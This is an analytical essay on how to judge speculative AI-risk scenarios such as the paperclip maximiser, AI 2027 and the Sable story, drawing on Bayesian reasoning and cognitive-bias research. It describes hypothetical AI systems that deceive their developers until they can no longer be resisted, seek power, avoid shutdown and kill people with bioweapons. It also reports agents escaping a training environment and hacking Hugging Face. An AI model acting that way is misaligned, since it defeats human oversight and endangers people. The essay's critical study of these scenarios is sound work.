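# How to weigh speculative AI-risk scenarios

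## What speculative AI-risk scenarios are and what they claim

A speculative AI-risk scenario describes how artificial intelligence might cause great harm under conditions that nobody has yet observed. Some of these scenarios end in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

A speculative AI-risk scenario often hangs together, with no obviously false step, but no experiment can settle whether it is true because the systems it describes do not exist. People who hear it for the first time still have to decide whether to change career, support a law, worry, or forget about it. Failing to refute the scenario is a poor reason to believe it, but plenty of true claims about the future were untestable when people first made them, so the lack of a test is also a poor reason to dismiss it.

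Three scenarios show how much the genre varies. The paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003, is an AI system far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It bears no malice, but it turns the Earth, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. In the takeover scenario, misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) gain lasting power over humanity. In many versions, they behave well until people can no longer resist effectively. Roko's basilisk comes from a 2010 post by a user named Roko on the internet forum LessWrong. In it, a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Roko reasoned that this threat gives people a motive to help now.

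### Four kinds of text

A speculative AI-risk scenario can be a thought experiment, a forecast, a planning scenario or a warning story. What it claims and what would count as a mistake depend on which of these it is.

A thought experiment is an imagined case that someone uses to test or support a claim by reasoning about what would follow. Galileo, for example, supposed that heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, yet the pair is heavier than either stone and so should fall faster than both. The supposition leads to a contradiction, no matter how often people actually drop stones tied together. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026), a methods paper for researchers in human-computer interaction, treats thought experiments as a kind of argument in which someone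 picks a case that isolates the relevant features, "regardless of its likelihood as a possible future", and then deduces what follows. On this reading, the paperclip maximiser tests whether great intelligence must bring decent goals with it, and the objection that no company would ask for that many paperclips misses the point.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so its likelihood matters most. It needs a probability, or at least a date and an outcome that someone can check.

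A planning scenario is a future against which someone tests a strategy. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, describes scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, in which planners compare strategies across several plausible futures instead of relying on one. One of its examples starts with the economist Anton Korinek's three timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about 5. It combines these with three degrees of difficulty in making AI safe, as distinguished by the AI company Anthropic. That gives nine futures, few enough to think through by hand, but the number grows quickly as dimensions are added. A study by Kilian and colleagues, which Convergence Analysis reviews, listed 14 dimensions with a total of 47 values, which give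 15,116,544 combinations, and used expert forecasts to reduce these to four.

Planners can consider an improbable scenario if it would expose a weakness in their plan. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario in which AI capabilities plateau and investment stalls, and it presents the baseline assumptions alongside the story. A reader who doubts that capabilities will plateau can still ask which policies would be mistakes if they did.

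A warning story is meant to make a danger feel real enough that people act. It claims only that something like this could happen and would be terrible. It can prompt people to act even if every detail is wrong, but it can also frighten them about a danger that doesn't exist.

### One text, several readings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) combines all four kinds. It tells a story of AI development from mid-2025 onwards, with numerical forecasts in a side panel and longer research supplements. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding and then AI research. China steals one of its models. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Before then, its researchers find signs, but not proof, that a model named Agent-4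 is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans stay in control.

The case for reading *AI 2027* as a forecast is strong. Its introduction gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it livelier, calls it "the forecast" in *Introducing AI 2027*. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported Kokotajlo's prediction of AI agents better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so".

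The team was more confident in some parts of the scenario than in others. In November 2025 they added a note to the site saying that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely single year can hold well under half of the probability. The plot details are less certain still. Eli Lifland, another co-author, told Daniel Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI-safety podcast AXRP, that the team tried to give their most likely guess on the main points and then filled in specifics that they knew to be unlikely. For instance, they had to name a goal for the misaligned AI, and Lifland recalled giving that guess "maybe 10% or 20%".

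He also described how such a story can be unrepresentative even if every step in it is the most likely one. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some wild event. The most likely version of any given month has no such event, so a three-year story written this way has none at all. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one wild event in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%.

Other features fit a planning scenario better. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare their work to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and invited readers to write rival branches. The work also includes a thought experiment. Lifland told Filan that the team tried to write a good ending for a world in which two or three months of slowdown would not be enough to make the AI safe, but could not come up with one that seemed realistic. They took this as a lesson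 about how hard the geopolitics would be. It is some evidence of that, though the failure may also reflect who was on the team. Lifland was also open about the work being a warning, and said they wrote a scenario partly because it feels more pressing than an abstract argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a rather similar story but don't present it as a prediction. The middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) follows a fictional AI named Sable to human extinction. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls this part a "sci-fi parable" in which the AI, after exploring many routes to power, releases a highly transmissible virus that seems mild. On the book's companion website, under *Resources for Part II*, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that a handful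 of individually plausible choices makes any one path very unlikely. They do predict extinction, because they think many paths lead to it.

The Sable story is an illustration and a warning, while the book's title is a conditional forecast, so they need different support. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page on the site, Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories might persuade better than one, and that the arguments in Part I "are what ultimately carry the case". They are right about the arguments. Their claim about more stories deserves some suspicion, because a hundred stories written by two people from the same assumptions could all be wrong if one of those assumptions were false.

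Critics have criticized both parts. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, from the AI start-up Mechanize, objects that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. That would be a fair criticism of the Sable story if anyone offered it as proof. A reviewer for Lawfare gets closer to the real dispute and finds the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. Finding flaws in the story's virus doesn't answer any of these questions.

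Defenders and critics both shift what they take a scenario to claim. A defender presents it as a forecast, then calls it only an illustration once someone criticises it. A critic finds one silly plot detail and declares the outcome refuted. Readers can avoid this by asking which sentences the author would bet on.

### Coherent, possible, plausible, probable

Coherence, possibility, plausibility and probability form a series of tests for a scenario, each harder to pass than the last. The series adapts the cone of possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures that futures researchers often draw. It adds coherence at the start and leaves out preferable, which is about what people want.

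A scenario is coherent if it has no contradictions and its parts fit and explain one another. One example is a program that plays perfect Go by looking up the best move for every legal position in a stored table. The description is consistent, but nobody will ever build the table, because Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

A scenario is possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature and the known facts. For example, stray radiation occasionally flips bits in computer memory. A run of such flips could turn a spam filter into a brilliant military strategist without violating any law of physics, but there is no reason to expect it.

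Calling a scenario plausible means that some evidence or known mechanism supports it, but doesn't assign it a probability. The goal that Lifland and his colleagues gave their fictional AI is plausible in this sense. In the story, training rewards the AI for gathering knowledge and influence as a means to finishing its tasks, until it wants knowledge and influence for their own sake. The team explains this mechanism at length, but Lifland estimates that their guess about the AI's goal is much more likely to be wrong than right.

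A scenario is probable if its probability is above one half. One scenario that easily passes all four tests is that some AI model released next year will confidently state a falsehood.

The word "plausible" causes the most trouble in practice. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the early arrival of superintelligence "strikingly plausible", which suggests a high probability without committing them to a number. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word differently, to mean easy to believe, when they describe their story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the real future to be full of messy details that would strain belief in a novel, much as social media would have baffled most people in 1925. A reader may therefore find a scenario plausible in this sense because it has been edited well.

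### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

There are no past inventions of superhuman AI from which to count how often it goes badly, so probability here means a degree of belief between 0 and 1, given the available evidence. One way to interpret this number is through bets. If someone's degree of belief in a claim is 0.2, a ticket that pays £5 if the claim is true is worth £1 to them.

Much of the confusion over AI scenarios comes from mixing up a probability with a conditional probability. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming B is true. Lifland told Filan that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans at less than 50%. This figure assumes a misaligned AI exists and doesn't measure how likely that is. The book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also conditional. A person could accept the claim and still expect humanity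 to survive because they expect nobody to build such an AI.

Bayes' rule tells a person how far to move when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim H and evidence E:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

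The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, a kitchen sink has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking on any given day, so the odds of a leak are 1 to 99. A sensor under the sink sounds on 90% of days with a leak and on 5% of days without one, a likelihood ratio of 90/5 = 18. When it sounds, the odds become 18 to 99, a probability of 18/117, or about 15%. Counting days gives the same answer. Over 10,000 days, the sensor sounds on 90 of the 100 days with a leak and on 495 of the 9,900 days without one, so 90 of the 585 alarms are real. The alarm is good evidence because it raises the probability of a leak about fifteenfold, but there is still probably no leak.

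The same calculation applies to a gripping scenario. The evidence is that a talented writer has produced a coherent story that ends in disaster. If talented writers could do that about as easily in a world where the disaster will never happen, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds should barely move. Any larger shift has to come from what the story contains, such as a mechanism the reader had not considered and can check.

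### "Epistemic status" labels

Many essays that present these scenarios open with a line such as "Epistemic status: speculative". The forum explainer *Epistemic status* quotes with approval a definition of this line as a short disclaimer about how confident the author is and what tests the thesis has passed.

The custom started with the pseudonymous blogger muflax (2011), who did not want to delete old posts after a change of mind, or to let readers think the old views still stood. The solution, described in *Epistemic State*, was to mark each page with an attitude such as "believed". In *About This Website*, the essayist Gwern defines the labels that head his own essays. Issa Rice, in *Belief*, quotes Gwern's account of where one of them came from: he took the idea from muflax and replaced most of the tags with a fixed scale of eight terms, from "certain" through "possible" to "impossible".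 Alexander popularized the label in a looser form years before AI 2027. The samples Appleton collects include one post that Alexander calls "total conjecture" and another that he calls "pretty good", but with no claim to originality.

The loose form can carry more information than a word on a scale if the author gives details. The forum explainer recommends stating possible biases, qualifications, hours spent, who gave feedback, and the main reason for the author's belief, which may not be the one that takes up most of the essay. Stating the main reason is particularly useful with scenarios, because the vivid part is often not the part that convinced the author.

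A label is still only the author's self-report. "Highly likely" is weak evidence when it comes from someone with a poor record, and a modest label does not improve a bad argument. It may not even make readers cautious. According to the explainer, people tend to absorb a post's conclusions despite the disclaimer, especially when the author has status. The explainer also describes how confidence can grow without new evidence. B believes a claim because A does, C believes it because A and B do, and then A and B become more confident because C agrees, even though the belief still rests only on whatever A had to begin with.

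A single label for a whole essay is also too coarse when its claims differ in strength, so the explainer suggests separate notes for separate sections. *AI 2027* does something close to this. When the story reaches the end of 2026, a box explains that the forecast up to that point relies heavily on extrapolated trends and is much better grounded than what follows. In the next stage, AI goes from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The team's rough median for this stage is about a year, but they think it could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster.

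## Checking why a scenario seems absurd or convincing

Many people make up their minds about a scenario before they reach the argument for it. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months, a decade ago, among people who thought the paperclip maximiser illustrated a real danger. He had heard the same short story about paperclips as they had, and it fascinated him, but he wasn't convinced and came to see the thinking behind it as rationalism taken to "a kind of madness".

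Asking clever people doesn't settle the matter, because they disagree. Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that some smart people take the risk of extinction seriously and others call it hysterical nonsense. A reader's first reaction has some value because it draws on everything they already know. But it also depends on what they want to be true and how well someone told the story, and they can't tell from the feeling alone which of these produced it.

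### How people handle conclusions they don't like

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people's wishes affect how they treat evidence. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a saliva test for a made-up enzyme. Each student wetted a strip of yellow paper and waited to see if it changed colour. It was ordinary paper, so it never did. Some students believed a change meant they were healthy, so a strip that stayed yellow was bad news. The others believed the reverse. The students who got bad news waited about half a minute longer before deciding the test was complete, and were more likely to test the strip again. Across this experiment and a follow-up, students who got bad news also rated the test as less accurate and listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have spoiled it.

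So the students checked bad news more carefully than good news. The effect in politics is modest but consistent. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) pooled 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants and found that people rated the same information more favourably when it suited their side, with an average correlation of about 0.25.

Wanting may not cause all of this. *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2020) objects that many such experiments cannot separate what people want from what they expect. A healthy student has good reason to be surprised by a deficiency, and under Bayes' rule people need more evidence to believe something surprising. So a reader who starts out thinking that an AI takeover is very unlikely can reasonably check the argument for it more carefully. But it would be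 a mistake for that reader to accept the first objection to the argument without checking the objection too.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Consider this one: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. Imagine a world in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and cheap cigarettes are not addictive. Both premises hold there and the conclusion is false. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people whether the conclusions of arguments like this one followed from the premises. People accepted them at these rates:

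| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 71% | 10% |

When the conclusion was unbelievable, people rejected nine in ten of the bad arguments, but also almost half of the good ones. When they believed the conclusion, they accepted most of the bad arguments. Other researchers have found the effect many times since, but they dispute its cause. *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs* (Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit, 2010) argued that a believable conclusion makes people readier to say "it follows" without making them worse at telling good arguments from bad.

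Most readers find human extinction by AI unbelievable, so they will be good at spotting the bad steps in a scenario but will also reject some good ones. Readers who already expect extinction should worry about accepting bad steps, as people did with 71% of the invalid arguments that had believable conclusions.

Laziness explains some of the rest. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) had people write arguments for their answers to logic problems and later judge arguments that other people had supposedly written. One of these was their own, and more than half of those who didn't notice rejected it. They did so more often when their answer was wrong, so they could have found the fault earlier but hadn't looked for it while the argument was theirs. In *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand found something similar with news headlines. Among 3,446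 participants, those who did better on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling false headlines from true ones, even when the headlines flattered their own politics. This is fairly good news, because laziness is easier to correct than wishful thinking.

### Dismissing a scenario without answering it

The quickest way to dismiss a scenario is to say it sounds like science fiction. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* explains that everyone knows the takeover scenario because films and novels are full of robots running amok. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, calls such scenarios "sci-fi" and says they appeal to a childish style of thinking.

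Films have made robot uprisings familiar, which is a good reason to distrust how easily one comes to mind. But that familiarity gives little reason to think the scenario is false, since novelists also wrote about atomic bombs and trips to the Moon before either happened. Grba (2025) objects more carefully in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of AI speculation. He allows that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but not valid foresight, because writers create it as drama for a popular audience. He is right about fiction, but his objection doesn't settle whether a particular scenario has support apart from the fiction it resembles.

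How strange a scenario seems is also an unstable guide to whether it will happen. In July 2026, as Singal recounts, a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of a training environment, worked out how to coordinate, and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. The incident doesn't make extinction likely, but it would have seemed quite silly to a reader in 2016, and anyone who dismissed scenarios for seeming silly would have wrongly ruled it out.

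People also avoid the argument by refusing to consider the hypothetical. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, a furious and funny attack on the AI industry, tells readers that autocorrect will not exterminate humanity. The essay was replying to two Anthropic researchers, one of whom put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. That estimate was about systems that companies have yet to build, not autocorrect. A sceptic can accept the hypothetical without accepting the forecast by saying, "If such a system existed, it would be dangerous, but I doubt that anyone will build one by 2036." The two sides can then argue about whether anyone will.

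### Explaining a belief by its holder's motives

Commentators describe several ways AI companies might benefit from fear of AI. Andrew (2025), in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter from the newsletter The Batch, accuses some entrepreneurs of using the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, and companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden competitors with regulation. Guerrero-Saade thinks doom helps the leading labs recruit. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of geniuses whose inventions no one else can understand. Defector suspects that the alarm is meant to make AI seem inevitable, so that people argue about how to build it and stop asking whether to.

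Some of this is probably true, and it affects how much weight a company's warning deserves. Bayes' rule shows how much a motive can reduce that weight. In an invented example, a reader gives some AI danger a 10% probability, and then a witness warns of it. A disinterested witness would give this warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the reader should move to about 31%. A witness who profits from fear would give the warning just as often if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is then 1.33, and the reader should move to about 13%. A motive can make a warning nearly worthless as evidence, but in this example the reader would need evidence about the danger itself to go below the original 10%.

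The industry's motives also don't explain where the scenarios came from. Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in 2003, twelve years before OpenAI was founded. Ball himself notes that warnings like these are years old, so his charge better explains why they get so much attention.

Motives are easy to find on every side, too. A company can gain from calling its product either dangerously powerful or safe. In the newsletter *AI #189*, thezvi, who is worried about AI risk, claimed in October 2026 that personal attacks had become the main strategy against people associated with AI safety. This may describe some of the critics, but it is also a claim about motives and doesn't show that their arguments are wrong.

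Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* shows better judgement. Its author has little patience for engineers who quote each other their personal odds of extinction, and he thinks most of them know very little about the fields they expect the catastrophe to come from. He still warns fellow critics against reflexively concluding that the companies are "just trying to scare us", because that fits their assumptions too easily. Defector also concedes that the alarmists may truly believe what they say. If they do, the marketing theory is much weaker, and the question is whether they are right. Its best evidence against them is that most people in the industry who predict doom keep going to work. This counts against their sincerity, or against the high odds they give, but less than it seems, because some of them think a more careless person would take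 their place.

A writer can explain why a belief spreads without claiming to have refuted it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a social pattern behind a long run of failed predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, but says at the outset that readers should judge each prediction's reasoning separately from the pattern.

### Accepting a scenario because it clicks

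People who accept a scenario too quickly often describe a moment when everything fell into place. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) tested whether that feeling can make a claim seem truer even when the feeling has nothing to do with the claim. They showed 300 people statements in which one word was scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Participants tried to unscramble the word, said whether they had felt an "aha" moment, and rated how true the statement was. They gave higher ratings when they had solved the anagram, even for false statements, and the effect was largest when they reported an aha (d = 0.63, a bit under two-thirds of a standard deviation).

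The finding has held up so far, though mostly in studies by the same group. In *Irrelevant Insights Make Worldviews Ring True* (2022), Laukkonen and colleagues used claims that are hard to check, such as that people's core qualities are fixed. In their first experiment, which had 3,000 participants and included a direct replication, people again rated the claims as truer when they solved the anagram and felt an aha. In a further experiment with 1,564 people, the effect appeared only when the aha came at the same time as the claim.

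The feeling that a scenario is absurd or convincing has some value. Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016) found that when people solve puzzles, the answers that come suddenly are correct more often than the ones they work out step by step. But puzzles have known answers and people get a lifetime of feedback on them, while nobody has had feedback on superintelligence.

A good scenario often contains a real insight. The paperclip maximiser makes many readers see for the first time that a machine could do terrible harm without hating anyone. That insight is correct and worth having, but the feeling of discovery may also make nearby claims more convincing, such as a claim that somebody will build this machine by 2030. The evidence for this effect comes from experiments with anagrams, so applying it to long scenarios is a guess. Still, readers can guard against it with little effort by writing down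 exactly what the insight was and checking whether the conclusion needs anything else.

Scenarios can also offer the pleasure of knowing something that most people have missed. In *Too Special to Be Duped*, Roland Imhoff and Pia Lamberty (2017) found a modest link between wanting to be unique and believing conspiracy theories. In one of their experiments, people already inclined towards such theories gave more support to a made-up one when they heard that only a minority believed it. AI risk is not a conspiracy theory, and this result concerns only people with that inclination. By 2026, the appeal had also partly shifted to scepticism. O'Connell observes that the people he once interviewed are no longer remotely fringe, so readers who dismiss the scenarios can now feel that they know better than the newspapers.

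### When to ignore an argument you can't refute

Some readers accept a scenario because they can't find a flaw in it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted in 2019), Scott Alexander defended rejecting some arguments even when you can't refute them. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around near-collisions between planets, and found him convincing. He then found a rebuttal just as convincing, and so on with each reply. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and that someone in this position should ignore the arguments and keep their prior belief. He was glad that most people do this by instinct, because someone who acts on every argument they can't answer will eventually act on a terrible one. He noted that even his cleverest friends couldn't refute the argument that we live in a computer simulation, but none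 of them lived as if it were true.

This follows from Bayes' rule. If false arguments about ancient history would convince Alexander as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and his being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true. For a specialist who finds 80% of true arguments and 20% of false ones convincing, the ratio is 4, so the specialist should take convincing arguments seriously.

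Anyone who applies the policy everywhere can never learn something surprising from an argument. In February 2020, the case for expecting a pandemic was largely an argument. Most countries had few known infections, but the number was doubling every few days. People who couldn't fault the arithmetic were following the policy when they wrongly felt that life would go on as normal.

So it matters how well a person judges arguments in the field. They can get a rough idea from their record, for example by checking how many of the arguments about AI that convinced them five years ago still look right. Alexander evidently trusts his judgment more on AI than on Velikovsky, because he puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% or higher. The policy also applies to arguments for safety. A reader who can't judge the case for doom probably can't judge a clever rebuttal of it either, and shouldn't be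 moved much by either one.

In a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, Maciej Cegłowski, who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, made two kinds of objection to the argument for AI risk. The first kind disputes the argument itself. Cegłowski said that Stephen Hawking was brilliant but would have had trouble getting a cat into a carrier, so intelligence is not the same as power. He also had a very intelligent roommate who mostly lay around, which he took to show that great intelligence needn't bring ambition. The second kind looks at the people who believe the argument and how it affects them. If people from a cult turned up with a good answer for everything, he said, it would still be sensible to notice their robes. He thought the AI-risk movement looked like a religion for programmers, full of grandiosity and promises of eternal life, and he asked what believing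 in it does to a person.

The inside objections are arguments that people can test. The example of Hawking's cat shows that a mind needs some way to act on the world, but not much more. Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat, and an AI system that can write emails can also ask people to do things. The example of the roommate is a fair counterexample to the idea that intelligence always comes with drive, but companies train AI systems to finish tasks and would not sell one that did nothing.

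The outside objections are harder to weigh. In a reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2017, Matthew Graves accepted that people have often expected the world to transform and have usually been wrong. He still went through the inside objections one at a time, on the grounds that somebody has to find out whether this case is different. The oddness of an idea's supporters is also weaker evidence against it than it feels. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy and on dating events in the Bible, but those interests were not evidence about whether his theory of gravity was right.

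Cegłowski's outside view resembles Alexander's helplessness but goes further. Alexander's reader doesn't change their mind, because the argument carries no information for them, while Cegłowski's reader becomes more doubtful because the believers seem like people who are usually wrong. Justifying that extra doubt takes evidence that such people are wrong more often on questions like this one, and a list of their eccentricities doesn't provide it.

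### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had done enough dismissing of people like him as "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates reward zingers, have selected audiences, and are no way to find the truth. Alexander replied with a long letter, and in November Pinker published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

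The letters contain a real argument about intelligence. Alexander quotes Pinker's claim that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He had made the point at more length in an earlier exchange, which Hanania quotes in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. There he compared general intelligence, the statistical factor behind IQ scores, to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody can build a supervehicle by extrapolating it.

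Alexander answers that his argument assumes very little about what "intelligence" means. He says that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that nobody has a good reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human level. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, across tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also cites a 2017 spoof in which Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to prove that machines can never be larger than humans. Their mock argument is that size has many dimensions, since a snake is long but not tall, but a cruise ship is still larger than a person.

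Alexander's argument is stronger here. The benchmark result is about AI models, so it avoids Pinker's objection that IQ only measures differences among people. It shows that different abilities have tended to rise together, which Alexander needs to argue that later models will be better at nearly everything. But it doesn't answer Pinker's other point. A very intelligent system that wants to build a virus or a factory still has to find out what works, and experiments take time whoever runs them. We don't know how much this would slow such a system down, and we can't work it out from a benchmark factor.

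Alexander also criticizes Pinker's record. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that the models would get much better, and each time they did. This is a fair argument because it bears on how far to trust Pinker's sense of where progress will stop. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his first letter, Pinker concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He could still be right about extinction, though, since a very capable system might be controllable.

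Pinker's other objections also contain arguments, mixed with some scorn. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that the worriers build long chains of abstract reasoning and throw in "one dubious assumption after another". This is a good objection once somebody names the assumption. Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) reports that he calls Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". It also reports that he sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. The point about chips is an argument, and Robbins gives Alexander's answer, that people will hand the power over. The line about moods is a joke that stands in for an argument about whether such numbers have any method behind them.

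Pinker opens the November essay by quoting the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which drones kill the surviving preppers in their bunkers. Picking the most lurid passage is ridicule, but he then fairly points out that Alexander has put the probability of extinction between one in five and one in three, so Alexander can't defend the passage by calling it only a scenario. Pinker also observes that the team's most likely year, 2027, is about six weeks away. He notes that their medians were later, but a reader could still easily think the team had predicted doomsday for 2027, when the date was for AGI.

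In his letter, Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and says it would be satisfying to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence, a phrase Pinker took as the title of his essay's first part. Alexander's grievance is about motives. In a post that Pinker quotes and disputes, he accuses Pinker of saying, or boosting others who say, that people only fear AI because they are male or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. If Pinker did so, Alexander is right to object. But whether Pinker has behaved honourably has no bearing on whether AI will kill anyone, and Alexander once made a similar point himself. In a passage that appears in Stafforini's *Steven Pinker*, he tells people who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect is beside the point, and that they should treat him as a black box that produces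 arguments for them to evaluate.

Pinker and Alexander disagree less than the insults suggest. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously and wants independent oversight, liability and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow down. They still disagree about whether systems much more capable than people would escape control, but a reader who had seen only the jokes might not know that this was the question.

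### Checks to run on a first reaction

A reader can ask whether the same argument would persuade them if it led to the opposite conclusion. Persuasion tries something like this when it tells readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible the claim becomes. But this only shows which ending they find easier to believe. A proper reversal keeps the reasoning fixed. For example, the essay includes vaccine design, even a universal vaccine, among AI's hoped-for benefits. An AI that can design vaccines can probably design viruses too, as the essay accepts, so a reader who is impressed by the first possibility but unconcerned by the second needs a further reason, such as evidence that defence is easier than attack. Similarly, someone who rejects an AI company's warnings because it profits from them should be equally sceptical of its promises to cure cancer.

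It also helps to state the other side's view so well that its holders would accept the summary. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a version of this in 2011 as the ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to pass for a believer in a view they reject. Pinker fails this test when he accuses people worried about AI of imagining that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", a phrase that readers pick out in a forum discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Their actual argument, which they call instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a system could seek power without any lust for it. Pinker's remark doesn't address this argument, though there may be good objections to it.

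In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi disagrees with Alexander about whether AI researchers should quit their jobs in protest. Before attacking Alexander's case, he sets it out step by step and labels this summary as his attempt at Caplan's test. Only Alexander can say whether the summary passes, but readers can compare it with the original.

The check with the best experimental support is to consider the opposite. It grew out of a 1979 study in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same two reports, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Each group thought the report supporting its own view was better research, and both said they had become more convinced. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated this with new instructions. They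 told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made hardly any difference. They told others to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite. These students rated the two reports much more evenly, and their views did not reliably become more extreme.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing part of the 1979 result. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) found that people said they had become more extreme, but that their attitudes before and after didn't show it. The lopsided ratings of the evidence have held up better, and the instruction is most useful for countering these.

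Trying to think of many reasons why a judgment might be wrong can make people more sure of it. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people who knew how an event had turned out to list ways it could have gone differently. Those asked for ten found it hard, and ended up more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable than those asked for two. Someone who has just read a frightening scenario, or a very funny rebuttal of one, should therefore look for only two good reasons why it might be wrong.

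## Writing the scenario out as an argument

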